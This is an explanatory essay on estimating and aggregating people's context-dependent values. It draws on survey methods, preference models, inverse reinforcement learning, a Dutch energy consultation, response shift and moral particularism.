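# Estimating and Combining People's Values When Those Values Shift

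## Values, contexts and the steps from behaviour to a collective view

A person who usually puts freedom above safety may reverse that order in an epidemic. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* to show that how people rank their values depends on their situation. This complicates the work of governments, researchers and artificial intelligence (AI) companies that try to estimate what people value and combine the estimates into a view that can represent a group.

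Suppose a survey reaches a million people who all rank freedom first in a quiet year and safety first in an epidemic. If half are interviewed before an outbreak and half after it, the results will show an evenly split population, even though everyone agrees on which value comes first in each situation. The researchers could report the earlier ranking, the later one, the split, or both rankings with the condition under which each holds. Reporting both rankings keeps the most information, but a government that must adopt a single policy still has to decide how to use them.

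Real people do not reverse so neatly. In *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2023) ran a weekly survey in 13 countries from March 2020 to January 2021 and collected over half a million responses. They asked how far people agreed that they would sacrifice their own rights and freedoms, during a crisis like the current one, for the health and well-being of society. Between late March and mid-June 2020, as cases and worry about health fell, willingness dropped modestly, by as much as a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread). Because the question always concerned a crisis then under way, the answers do not show how people would rank these values in ordinary times. Still, the link between worry and willingness held up when the researchers allowed for lasting differences between respondents. People may have come to think the disease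 less dangerous, or to care more about their liberties at any given level of danger, and Alsan and colleagues do not try to separate the two explanations.

### The basic terms

A *value* is a general standard, such as freedom or safety, by which a person judges options better or worse. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz set out what most theorists agree on in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2023), written for the European Social Survey, a recurring survey of attitudes across Europe. Values are beliefs tied to feelings, and they refer to desirable goals. They apply across situations, so honesty can matter at work, in sport and among strangers. People use them as standards and rank them by importance. Most actions involve several values at once, and the trade-off among them guides the action. Going to church may serve tradition and security but sacrifice some pleasure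 and independence. People seldom notice these trade-offs. They become aware of their values when an action has conflicting implications for things they cherish (Schwartz, 2022), which is one reason simply asking people for their values does not always work.

A *preference* is a ranking of particular options, and it may rest on several values. Someone who prefers a curfew to open bars may care about infection, or about sleep. In *Finding our common moral values*, Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025) argue that a value, unlike an item on a ballot, includes a judgement on each possible action. Established methods for combining votes are therefore not enough, because people can't use a ranking of values to choose an action without those judgements.

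*Priority*, or weight, is how much a value matters to a person relative to their other values. Somebody who buys local asparagus although lettuce is cheaper gives sustainability priority over thrift, at least when buying vegetables. *Interpretation* is a person's judgement of how much an option promotes or harms a given value. A *value system* consists of a person's values, the priority of each, and the person's interpretation of each option under each value.

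The *context* consists of the features of a situation, including its time, that may alter priorities or interpretations. *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence* (Liscio, 2024) includes location and the people one is talking to. Researchers disagree about how much context belongs in the measurement of values. Schwartz wants questions that refer to no particular situation, because answers to questions about particular situations change with current events. One well-known questionnaire sorts people into "materialists" and "post-materialists" partly by whether they choose "fighting rising prices" as a national goal. When researchers substituted "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed, and the direction depended on whether inflation or unemployment was high at the time. Schwartz considers this a fault in the questionnaire. By contrast, Liscio and colleagues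 argue that general lists of values are not specific enough for practical decisions and that some of the listed values are irrelevant to the decision at hand.

The two positions differ less than they seem to, because a value can be relevant everywhere while its priority changes with context. The person in the epidemic still values freedom, but gives it less weight relative to safety than before.

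### Interpretation and priority

Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, use the example of two mourners at a funeral to separate how people interpret a value from how much priority they give it. Both mourners want above all to show respect, but one grew up in a Western culture and wears black, while the other grew up in an Asian culture that favours white and wears white. They give respect the same priority but disagree about which clothes express it. An observer who knew only the Western custom would wrongly conclude that the mourner in white cared little for respect. A third guest, who knows that black is expected but wears a red coat because the day is cold, does have different priorities.

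Lera-Leri and colleagues represent an interpretation as a number between −1 and 1. For the Western mourner, black clothes score above zero for the value of respect, and colourful clothes score below zero.

The same confusion can arise over law. Abia and colleagues imagine two people who both rank security first. One wants widespread gun ownership so that people can protect themselves, and the other wants strict gun control. A legislator could not infer either person's view on guns from an accurate report that both put security first.

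Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, put the distinction into numbers. Four friends must choose between a private car and car sharing, and they care about power (here, control over where they go), tradition and safety. Each friend scores both options from 1 to 7 under each value, which gives the interpretations, and divides a total weight of 1 among the values, which gives the priorities. The second friend is a nervous driver who is used to sharing lifts:

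| | Power | Tradition | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Private car | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Car sharing | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The simplest way to get a preference from such a table is to multiply each score by its weight and add the results. The private car then scores 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.6, and car sharing scores 4.4, so this friend prefers car sharing. If the weight on power rises above one third while every score stays the same, the private car scores higher, however the friend divides the remaining weight, so a change of priority alone can reverse the preference.

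The first and fourth friends are a different case. The first scores the private car 7 and car sharing 1 under every value, and the fourth does the opposite. Any weighted average of sevens is seven, so no change in either friend's priorities could bring them to the same choice. Their disagreement is entirely about interpretation, and a study that estimated only their priorities would miss it.

Some researchers deliberately leave interpretation out of the comparison. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that everyone interprets values the same way and lets only priorities differ, which makes people easier to compare. Under that assumption, a researcher can't say that the two mourners interpret respect differently, and has to say either that they hold different values or that one of them gives respect less weight. For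 such cases, Abia and colleagues suggest lengthening the list of values, for instance by replacing "security" with "public security" and "private security". Whether two people interpret one value differently or hold two different values thus depends partly on how the researcher draws up the list, but the choice has to be the same throughout a study or its results mean little.

### Three steps, and Amber

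Liscio and colleagues divide the work into three steps. The raw material is behaviour, which for them includes both the choices people make and the reasons they give. *Identification* finds the values that matter in the context of the decision. *Estimation* infers each person's value system, by means that run from questionnaires to software that learns priorities from choices. *Aggregation* combines the individual value systems by some rule into a collective one, or into several where people fall into distinct groups. The usual name for the result is a *consensus*, even if nobody agrees with it. (In the 2024 thesis Liscio draws the lines a little differently: recognising values in written text becomes a step of its own, and the process stops at the individual.)

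A consultation in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân illustrates these steps. In 2020, residents divided 100 points among six energy policies and explained their choices in writing. Researchers identified the five values that came up most in the explanations: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. They used the points and explanations together to estimate how each participant ranked the five values, and Lera-Leri and colleagues then aggregated the rankings. Residents gave an average of 29 points to the plan in which the municipality takes the lead, and under 5 to becoming a major energy supplier for the country. The reasons for this preference can't be inferred from the points alone, and a council needs them when it later considers an option that was not on the list.

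Any step can go wrong, and the result does not show which one did. Liscio and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary participant called Amber. Policymakers hold an online discussion about COVID-19 rules, and software estimates a value system for each participant and one for the whole group. Amber's differs noticeably from the group's. Suppose, for illustration, that the group's puts safety first and hers puts freedom first.

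If the software ranks freedom first for Amber, a café owner, and safety first for her group, there are several possible explanations. The list of values may have been too short. Amber may have opposed closures because her staff would lose their wages, and with no entry for livelihoods, the software filed her objection under freedom. Alternatively, the list may have been adequate, but the software may have misclassified her reason. For example, she may have voted against a curfew because she expected it to crowd everyone into the shops at the same hours, which is a concern about safety. It is also possible that the estimate for Amber is right and the one for the group is wrong. The rule that combined the value systems may have given great influence to a few people with extreme views, and another rule would have put the consensus close to Amber's view. Finally, both estimates may be right,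 and Amber may care more about freedom than her neighbours do.

The remedies differ, and a longer list helps in the first case but not the second. Liscio and colleagues propose that a software assistant ask Amber specific questions, such as why she supported a particular proposal, and show her the values it found in her arguments. Her answers could reveal a missing value or a misread vote, but they would reveal less about the aggregation rule, whose effect also depends on everyone else's data. The gap may also remain after she has answered all the questions, because it may be real.

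The epidemic adds another possibility, that Amber wrote her comments in a week when few people were ill and most of the others wrote theirs at the peak. Each estimate would then be correct for the time the comments were written, and the apparent disagreement between Amber and her neighbours would come from the difference in timing. Unless someone recorded the dates and used them, the output will look the same as before.

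### Uses, and two questions

Public bodies want such aggregates in energy policy and in participatory budgeting, in which residents propose and vote on ways to spend part of a public budget. Abia and colleagues cite a count of more than 10,000 participatory budgeting processes worldwide in 2021. Their main weakness is low turnout. Paris, which Abia and colleagues describe as one of the most successful, drew 137,622 participants in 2023, about 6.5 per cent of its population. Some studies also suggest that participants tend to be better off than those who do not take part. A value system estimated for the whole city could correct for the missing residents, provided that the estimate does not rely on the same people who vote.

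The stakes are higher in organ allocation, where the people who write the rules for ranking patients for a scarce kidney or liver have to weigh urgency against expected benefit and time spent waiting. They may reasonably want to know how the public would weigh these factors.

AI developers have a similar interest, because choosing how a model behaves means taking sides on questions that divide its users. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide on how the company's models should behave. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behaviour it intends. Respondents largely agreed with the document, and the company made some changes where they did not. In 2026 OpenAI wrote that it was continuing to invest in this kind of public feedback.

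All these projects face a factual question about what people value in which contexts, and a normative question about which of those values should count and how much. Better data help with the factual question but cannot settle the normative one. Whoever draws up the list of values or picks the rule for combining them has already answered part of the normative question.

Suppose the government of the million people knows both of their rankings exactly. In a quiet year, it drafts a law on emergency powers and consults them. They put freedom first, though they will put safety first in an epidemic, when the law restricts them. Two ministers, both correct about what people value, disagree about which ranking should govern. One argues for the epidemic ranking because the law will apply only in epidemics. The other replies that people judge poorly when they are afraid, and that the point of legislating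 in advance is to hold them to what they think when they are calm.

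## Estimating the values of one person

The two ministers disagree about rankings that they know exactly. A real government has to infer people's rankings from their questionnaire answers, their choices between options, the reasons they give, and what they do when nobody is surveying them. The same person can seem to have different priorities depending on which evidence a researcher uses.

### Questionnaires

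Most value questionnaires start from a fixed list of values, and Schwartz's is one of the most influential. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) derives this list from three tasks everyone faces: meeting biological needs, coordinating with other people and keeping groups going. Values represent the goals these tasks require, so people in every culture should recognise them. The original list has ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for people one knows) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature).

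Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. One action can serve neighbouring values together, while values on opposite sides conflict. Self-direction, stimulation and hedonism are opposite security, conformity and tradition; power and achievement are opposite benevolence and universalism. In the epidemic example, freedom falls mainly under self-direction and safety under security, so the theory predicts that people will have to give up some of one to get more of the other. Schwartz treats the circle as a continuum that researchers may divide into as many values as they find useful, and the current version has 19.

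Schwartz has built four questionnaires on his theory of values. In the oldest one, respondents rate 57 abstract terms, such as "equality" and "wealth", from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). This works only if people know their own values in the abstract. The later questionnaires describe people, such as a woman who finds it important to have a good time, and respondents say how much each person is like them.

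Short questionnaires measure each value crudely. In the 21-item version, which the European Social Survey used in its first eleven rounds, the ten values have an average reliability of 0.57, where 1 would mean that the items for a value always rise and fall together. The newest version, with 57 items, reaches 0.77. Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz discuss tests of the short version in which the estimated correlations between neighbouring values came close to 1 or exceeded it. Since a true correlation cannot exceed 1, these estimates mean that the answers do not separate the two values. A researcher can therefore say with some confidence whether a respondent puts self-direction above security, but can hardly say whether the respondent puts tradition above conformity.

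Respondents can either rate each value separately or rank the values against one another. Ratings record how important a value is in itself, but most people rate nearly everything as somewhat or very important. Schwartz corrects for this by subtracting each person's average rating from all their ratings. A person who rates freedom 6 and safety 5, with an average of 5, then gets the same scores as one who rates them 4 and 3, with an average of 3. Another solution is to make people choose, as in the survey behind *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*. Respondents saw 21 sets of five items and picked the most and least important in each. Every item appeared five times, and every pair of items appeared together once.

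The format makes little difference to a group's average ordering of values. In *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, both formats put benevolence first and power last among Schwartz's ten values, and only tradition and hedonism changed places. In *The measurement of values in surveys*, Alwin and Krosnick compared ratings with rankings from the 1980 US General Social Survey and also found a similar average order. But the two formats gave different results for how values go together within individuals. Moving one value up a ranking pushes another down, whereas a person can rate every value highly. The choice of format therefore partly determines in advance whether one person's values are estimated as competing with each other.

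Although Schwartz's questionnaires don't specify a situation, respondents may have one in mind. Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025), in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*, describe a trial of a new 20-item version with 21 people in Germany, some of them refugees from Ukraine. Several of the Ukrainians asked the interviewers whether to answer as they were before the war or as they were now. One comment was that traditions did not matter at the moment, because they were living in a foreign culture. The researchers added the word "now" to the instructions, which tells respondents to answer as they currently are but means that the survey doesn't record their earlier values.

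### Finding the values that matter for a decision

A general list of values may leave out the one that matters for a particular decision. In *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues propose Axies, a method for drawing up a list from what people write about that decision.

A small group of annotators first works separately. Software turns each public comment into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses these numbers to give an annotator the comment least like those the group has already seen. The annotator lists any value behind the comment, adds keywords, and stops when new comments no longer change the list. Then the group meets to combine the lists. The software shows them the two most similar values, and they merge them, reword them or leave them separate before moving to the next pair. Finally, for each value, they write down the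 goal of someone who holds it.

Two groups of three researchers applied Axies to nearly 60,000 comments on lifting Dutch COVID-19 rules and about 3,200 from the Súdwest-Fryslân energy consultation, reading only a small part of each collection. For each topic, they worked separately for a little over an hour and met for about two hours. The lists of values for the energy consultation include landscape preservation and energy independence. One COVID-19 list includes economic prosperity, defined as being able to afford what one needs, so Amber's worry about her staff's wages would have fit under that value.

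Two policy experts, who did not know which list a value came from, judged the values drawn from each topic more useful for decisions on that topic than Schwartz's ten. When 72 online workers labelled comments with values, they used the Axies values more often and agreed more about where those values applied. But they found Schwartz's values clearer than those on the energy lists, and agreement was low with every list. The two groups of annotators who made the lists also produced different ones. For example, "fairness" on one energy list corresponded to both "equal opportunities" and "regional benefits" on the other. All six of these annotators were highly educated, lived in the Netherlands and did research on values, so annotators from other backgrounds might differ more.

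### Choices between options

With a list in hand, a researcher can estimate priorities from choices. A standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a score, *s*. A person who compares A with B chooses A with probability

P(A over B) = exp(*s*_A) / (exp(*s*_A) + exp(*s*_B)).

Dividing the probability of choosing A by the probability of choosing B gives the odds, and the logarithm of the odds is *s*_A − *s*_B. If the scores are equal, the person chooses each option half the time. If one score is higher by 1, the person chooses that option 73 per cent of the time, and a difference of 2 raises this to 88 per cent.

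To infer priorities from scores, the researcher treats each option's score as a weighted sum, as in the car-sharing example. The log odds of choosing one option over another then equal the weighted sum of the differences between them under each value. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two routes. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability; the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The scores are negative because they measure time and fuel spent. If a driver gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability 1, the totals are −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the motorway. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this driver takes the motorway 55 per cent of the time.

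A researcher has to work backwards. If the driver takes the motorway 55 per cent of the time, the log odds are 0.2, and so

−0.3 × (weight of efficiency) + 0.8 × (weight of sustainability) = 0.2.

Weights of 2 and 1 satisfy this equation, but so do 0 and 0.25. A second comparison can determine the weights. Suppose two other routes use the same fuel, but one scores 0.5 higher for efficiency, and the driver takes it 73 per cent of the time. The log odds are then 1, so the weight of efficiency must be 2, and the first equation gives a weight of 1 for sustainability. In practice, nobody faces the same two routes hundreds of times in identical conditions, so researchers pool many different choices and use a computer to search for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

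Each weight depends on the units in which its value is scored. If the researcher measured time in units half as long, every efficiency score would double and the estimated weight would halve, although the driver had not changed. Saying that efficiency matters "twice as much to her" therefore means little without the units. The overall size of the weights is also ambiguous. Doubling both would raise the motorway's share from 55 to 60 per cent, but the researcher could not tell from the data whether such a driver cares more about both values or just chooses less erratically.

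### Conduct

Outside surveys, people rarely choose between neat pairs of options. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for estimating their values from their actions. In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions collect the most reward. Inverse methods start with the actions and look for rewards that would explain them.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies one such method to drivers on a map of 714 road segments in Shanghai. The program first learns how well each segment serves sustainability, comfort and efficiency by using comparisons of routes on one value at a time. It then guesses how much weight a driver gives each value, computes which routes someone with those weights would take, and compares how often the predicted and observed routes use each segment. It adjusts the weights to reduce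 the difference and repeats until the frequencies match.

The observed drivers were simulated, so the researchers knew their true weights. The program reproduced the drivers' routes exactly, but sometimes with the wrong weights. One driver gave sustainability 0, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, and the program estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so drivers who care about either value choose much the same routes. The estimates would therefore work well for predicting traffic, but they could badly mislead a council trying to decide whether residents would accept a slower but cleaner bus.

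In a second simulation, firefighters weighed professional procedure against saving lives at any risk. The estimated weights were within about 0.002 of the true ones, and the estimates predicted over 99 per cent of preferences between randomly chosen courses of action. This accuracy is weak evidence of how well the method would work on real people, because the simulated agents chose exactly as the model assumes and the program had access to their complete decision rules. An observer of real people would have only a sample of their behaviour.

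Even unlimited observations of a person's behaviour would not reveal all their preferences. Someone who always picks A when B and C are also available never shows which of B and C they prefer. Mistakes are a deeper problem, because they can look like preferences. A driver who crawls through the city centre every morning may want to arrive quickly but misjudge the traffic, or may judge it correctly and enjoy the streets. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) cites 2018 work by Mindermann and Armstrong on why an observer cannot infer both a person's preferences and how rational the person is. Behaviour depends on a person's aims and how they pursue them. Someone who always chooses the best means to their aims would behave exactly like someone with the opposite aims who always chooses the worst means. More observations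 do not help, because both explanations fit all of them, and preferring simple explanations does not single out the right one.

A researcher has to assume something about people's mistakes, for example that they are random, as in the Bradley–Terry model. If the assumption is wrong, the estimated values will be wrong too. Someone who stayed at home in an epidemic because they greatly overestimated the danger would seem to give safety a very high priority.

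### Choices with reasons

People can also explain their choices. In Súdwest-Fryslân, 876 of the 1,376 participants explained at least one of their allocations, writing 3,229 comments in total. Liscio and colleagues combine the points and the comments using a method that Siebert and others first presented in 2022.

The method starts from a table showing which of the five values are relevant to which policy. A value counts as relevant, with a 1 in the table, if at least 20 comments on the policy mention it. Take a participant who divides the 100 points as 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0:

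| | Municipality leads (30) | Residents do it themselves (40) | Market decides (10) | Large-scale generation in few places (20) | Storage (0) | Major supplier (0) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
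| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 70 |

A value's score is the sum of the points for the policies it is relevant to, so nature and landscape gets 30 + 40 + 20 = 90. Leadership and cooperation tie at 80. If the participant mentions cooperation in a comment and doesn't mention leadership in any, cooperation ranks higher.

The points alone give a poor estimate. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to every policy, so it scores 100 and ranks first, alone or tied, however a participant divides the points. Self-determination ranks last here, although the policy of letting residents do it themselves received the most points. This happens because the table treats all relevant values alike. It gives self-determination and cost-effectiveness a 1 for that policy, although comments on the policy mentioned self-determination 305 times and cost-effectiveness 85 times.

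An individual's comments can be used to correct the table. Suppose this participant wrote only one comment, in support of letting residents do it themselves, and it mentions only self-determination. The comment conflicts with the points, which rank self-determination below four other values. In such a conflict, the method follows the comment. It treats the other four values as irrelevant to that policy for this participant and changes their entries in the column to 0, which takes 40 points from each. Self-determination keeps its 70 and moves from last place to first, ahead of cost-effectiveness with 60, nature and landscape with 50, and the other two with 40 each.

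A participant's comments can also conflict. A participant may defend the first policy by citing leadership and the second by citing self-determination, which suggests opposite rankings of the two values. In that case, the method stops counting self-determination towards the first policy and leadership towards the second.

Liscio and colleagues justify giving reasons this much authority by citing the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing something includes treating it as a reason when deliberating. A value that guided a deliberate choice should therefore appear in the person's explanation. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, however, has argued that moral judgements come mainly from intuition, not reasoning. Liscio and colleagues respond that they want to support public deliberation and do not claim to model how individuals reach moral judgements. Another problem is that people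 omit what seems obvious. A resident who writes only about self-determination may care just as much about cost but see no need to say so, and the method would still take 40 points from cost-effectiveness.

To test the method, two evaluators who knew the consultation read participants' points and comments and judged which of two values mattered more to each participant. Where the evaluators agreed, the full method matched them 2.64 times as often as the points alone did. Comments alone did almost as well as the full method. But the evaluators agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both made, and nobody asked the participants which value mattered more to them. The comments therefore bring the estimates closer to an outside reader's judgement, which may be wrong.

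### Reading the reasons by computer

Human annotators had already labelled the values in the comments for that test, but in a large consultation software would have to do it. Older programs count words from a list for each value, so they miss values that a comment only implies. Liscio and colleagues instead trained RobBERT, a Dutch language model from 2020, on the labelled comments. It scored 0.64 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. Estimating rankings from the model's labels instead of the human ones changed a participant's ranking, on average, by about as much as swapping two neighbouring values would.

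Current language models are far more capable than RobBERT and would probably make fewer such errors, but some of the problems are in the labels. The annotators recorded only the values that supported a policy. If a resident accepts wind turbines although they spoil the view, the labels omit the resident's concern for the landscape. The labels are also unevenly spread across policies. Of 458 mentions of leadership, 349 occur in comments on the policy in which the municipality leads, so a program could learn to recognise the policy instead of the value.

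Follow-up questions like the ones for Amber could catch some of these errors. Liscio and colleagues would begin with the participants whose points and comments suggest the most different rankings, and ask them whether the software has labelled their comments correctly. The answers would correct these participants' estimates and serve as new training examples, which would improve the labels for everyone else. The researchers tested this only in simulation, using the existing human labels in place of participants' answers. Picking participants by how much their two rankings differed worked no better than picking them at random. One likely reason is that it favoured people who had written little. Their few comments left most values tied, and a ranking full of ties differs greatly from one based on points, even if the person's views are consistent.

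Besides confirming or correcting a label, real participants who learn that their points and comments suggest different priorities might redistribute the points, rewrite their comments or decide that they were wrong about what matters. Liscio and colleagues welcome this as self-reflection, but it makes the answers harder to interpret, because a revised answer may mean either that the software misread the person or that the person changed their mind.

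## What can change when a person's values seem to shift

An answer can change for reasons besides a misreading or a change of mind. Suppose Amber, the café owner, fills in a questionnaire in January and rates freedom 6 and safety 5 out of 7. In March, after an outbreak has begun, she rates freedom 5 and safety 6. Her estimated priorities have reversed, but she may only have wavered between two close ratings, reacted to how the questionnaire was written, or understood its words or scale differently. She may also have learned something new about the outbreak, put safety first until it ends, or changed her priorities permanently.

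### Changes in the answers alone

*Noise* is variation in answers that reflects no difference in what a person values. If freedom and safety matter about equally to Amber, she may put one a point ahead today and the other a point ahead tomorrow. A researcher can check for noise by asking her the same questions again within days, while nothing else has changed. If her answers flip back and forth, one flip between January and March is weak evidence that her values changed. Noise roughly cancels out in the average of a large group, so if thousands of her neighbours move towards safety together, something other than noise must explain it.

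An *effect of wording or order* is a difference in answers caused by how the researcher presents the questions. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, give the example that people accept a medical treatment more readily when told that 90 per cent of patients survive than when told that 10 per cent die. If the March questionnaire opened with a page on hospital admissions, Amber would have been thinking about infection when she reached the item on safety. Repeating the questionnaire would reproduce the effect, so a better check is to give two versions to random halves of the sample on the same day. If the halves then differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the version.

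The words or the scale may also have changed meaning for Amber. Quality-of-life researchers call this *response shift*. They became interested in it partly because some patients with life-threatening diseases report stable or improving quality of life. In 1999 Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz (not the Shalom Schwartz of the value questionnaires) distinguished three forms. In *recalibration*, a person's internal standard moves. Someone who rated their back pain 5 out of 10 may rate the same pain 3 after suffering the far worse pain of a kidney stone. In *reprioritisation*, the components of quality of life change in importance. After a car crash leaves someone permanently disabled, for example, friendships may come to matter more to them than physical ability. In *reconceptualisation*, a person redefines what they are rating. After a depression, they may start counting exhaustion as part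 of mental health rather than physical health.

Vanier and colleagues define response shift as a change in scores that a change in the thing being measured does not fully explain, and they treat recalibration, reprioritisation and reconceptualisation as ways this can happen. A change in what matters to patients makes their scores harder to compare for a researcher measuring how well they are doing, but it is what a researcher estimating priorities is looking for. If the thing being measured is a person's priorities, then by this definition reprioritisation is a real shift in values, and only the other two distort the measurement.

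Recalibration alone would not easily reverse the order of Amber's values. If she now reserves high ratings for fewer things and rates everything a point lower, freedom stays ahead, and subtracting her average rating removes the change. Reconceptualisation could reverse the order more easily, because "safety" may have meant protection from burglars in January and protection from infection in March. The simplest check is to ask her what she had in mind. Another is to have her choose between fully described options, such as more police patrols or longer opening hours, without using the word "safety".

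Another check is the *then-test*, in which people rate both how they are now and how they were before a programme, so that both ratings use the same standard. George Howard and others proposed it in 1979 after studying a programme designed to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards than before, yet in interviews they called the programme beneficial. Howard's group suspected that their standard of what counts as dogmatic had changed. In March, a researcher could likewise ask Amber how important freedom was to her in January. If she says 5, the same as now, her standard may have changed while her priority did not. However, people partly reconstruct their past from their present state and their beliefs about whether they have changed, so someone who expects to have improved may remember their past as worse than it was.

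Recalibration can also hide a change, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the value stayed the same. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* discusses patients who were recovering from surgery but reported no improvement in their quality of life, possibly because their standards rose as they recovered.

### New facts, circumstances and lasting change

The other explanations involve how Amber judges the options and how she ranks her values. Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025), in *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, write the score a person gives an option in context *c* as

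score(option, *c*) = sum over values of [weight of the value in *c* × interpretation of the option under the value].

This is the weighted sum from the car-sharing example, except that the weights may now differ between contexts. Suppose the option is to close the bars, and leaving them open scores 0. In January Amber gives closure −0.5 for freedom and 0.2 for safety, and weights those values 0.6 and 0.4. Her total score is −0.30 + 0.08 = −0.22, so she opposes closure. In March her total score is 0.06, so she supports it.

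*New facts with unchanged priorities* could explain this. If Amber learns that the disease spreads in crowded rooms, she may raise closure's safety score from 0.2 to 0.9. With her old weights, the total is then −0.30 + 0.36 = 0.06. *Priorities that depend on context* could explain it equally well. If the outbreak changes her weights to 0.2 for freedom and 0.8 for safety, but her interpretations stay as they were in January, the total is also −0.10 + 0.16 = 0.06.

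A researcher might be able to tell the two explanations apart by asking her about something unrelated to infection, since her opinion on bars fits both. Suppose she scores a compulsory helmet law for cyclists at −0.3 for freedom and 0.3 for safety. The law's weighted total is −0.06 with the January weights and 0.18 with the March weights. If she still opposes the law in March, the new facts probably explain her change of mind about bars, and if she now supports it, her weights have probably changed. The researcher could also state the facts in the question, asking in both months about a closure that would prevent a hundred infections. The survey by Alsan and colleagues did not hold the danger constant in this way.

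A *lasting change of priorities* is one that remains when the old circumstances return. The formula can also represent this kind of change, because a context includes its time, so Amber can have one set of weights before March and another after it. If her January weights come back when the outbreak ends, the change depended on the outbreak and was not lasting. The March data can't show whether they will come back, so somebody has to ask her again later. Even then the circumstances are not quite the same, because she now remembers an epidemic.

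### Learning weights for each context

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose a two-part program to estimate such weights. The first part uses an option's features, such as the length and average speed of a driver's route, to estimate how well the option serves each value. The second part, which is separate for each person, turns features of the context, such as whether the trip is for business or leisure, into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1.

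As in the simulation of Shanghai drivers, the program learns the interpretations from comparisons on one value at a time and looks for the weights that best reproduce each person's choices. Each choice now comes with a record of its context. Because the program learns from features of contexts, it can also predict choices in a context the person has never faced.

Each person has their own weights, but everyone shares the same interpretations, and *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats sharing them as necessary for comparing people. In this design, the interpretations also stay the same across contexts. If the program's description of "closing the bars" leaves out how the disease spreads, the program can only account for Amber's new support by moving weight from freedom to safety, even if all she did was read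 the news. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave interpretations that vary by person or context to future work, along with tests on real data. In February 2026, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* still listed context-dependent weights for future investigation. Weights are attractive because a person can read them, which is hardly possible with a neural network that combines the values in a more complicated way.

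### The particularist argument

The program assumes that there is a pattern in how weights depend on context. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy has given reasons to doubt this, in defence of a position called *moral particularism*. A Harvard course handout, *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), sets out the structure of his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A feature that counts in favour of an act in one case can count against it, or not count at all, in another.
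2. Which of these happens depends on the rest of the situation, and no finite rule covers all the ways in which the rest can matter.
3. No finite rule states how the reasons in a case combine into a verdict.
4. So we should not expect any finite moral principles without exceptions.

Dancy's argument is about what is right, not what people value. But if people's values respond to reasons in the way he describes, the argument also applies to estimating those values. A context-free weight would be the amount a value counts whatever else is true, and by the first premise no such quantity exists.

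Dancy supports the first premise, known as *holism about reasons*, with examples. Having borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to return it to you, but it is no reason at all if you stole the book from the library. Pleasure usually counts in favour of an act, but a boy's pleasure in squashing worms counts against squashing them. Dancy adds that reasons for belief work the same way. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to think it is red, but it is a reason to think it is blue if I have taken a drug that swaps how red and blue things look. He finds it incredible that moral reasons should work differently.

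The formula can represent some of these cases. The theft of the book would reduce a weight to zero. Other circumstances strengthen a reason, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a joke that relieves a needlessly sombre mood. But the boy's pleasure would need either a negative weight, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues rule out, or an interpretation that changes with the context.

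Holism alone does not establish the conclusion because, as critics of particularism point out, reasons may vary from case to case and still follow a rule. On one reading of Kant, for example, happiness counts in favour of an act whenever its pursuit is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. Weights that depend on context in a regular way would follow such a rule, so the case against estimating them rests on the second premise. Holism is also a claim about possible cases. Even if it is true, a value could count the same way in every situation a survey will ever ask about.

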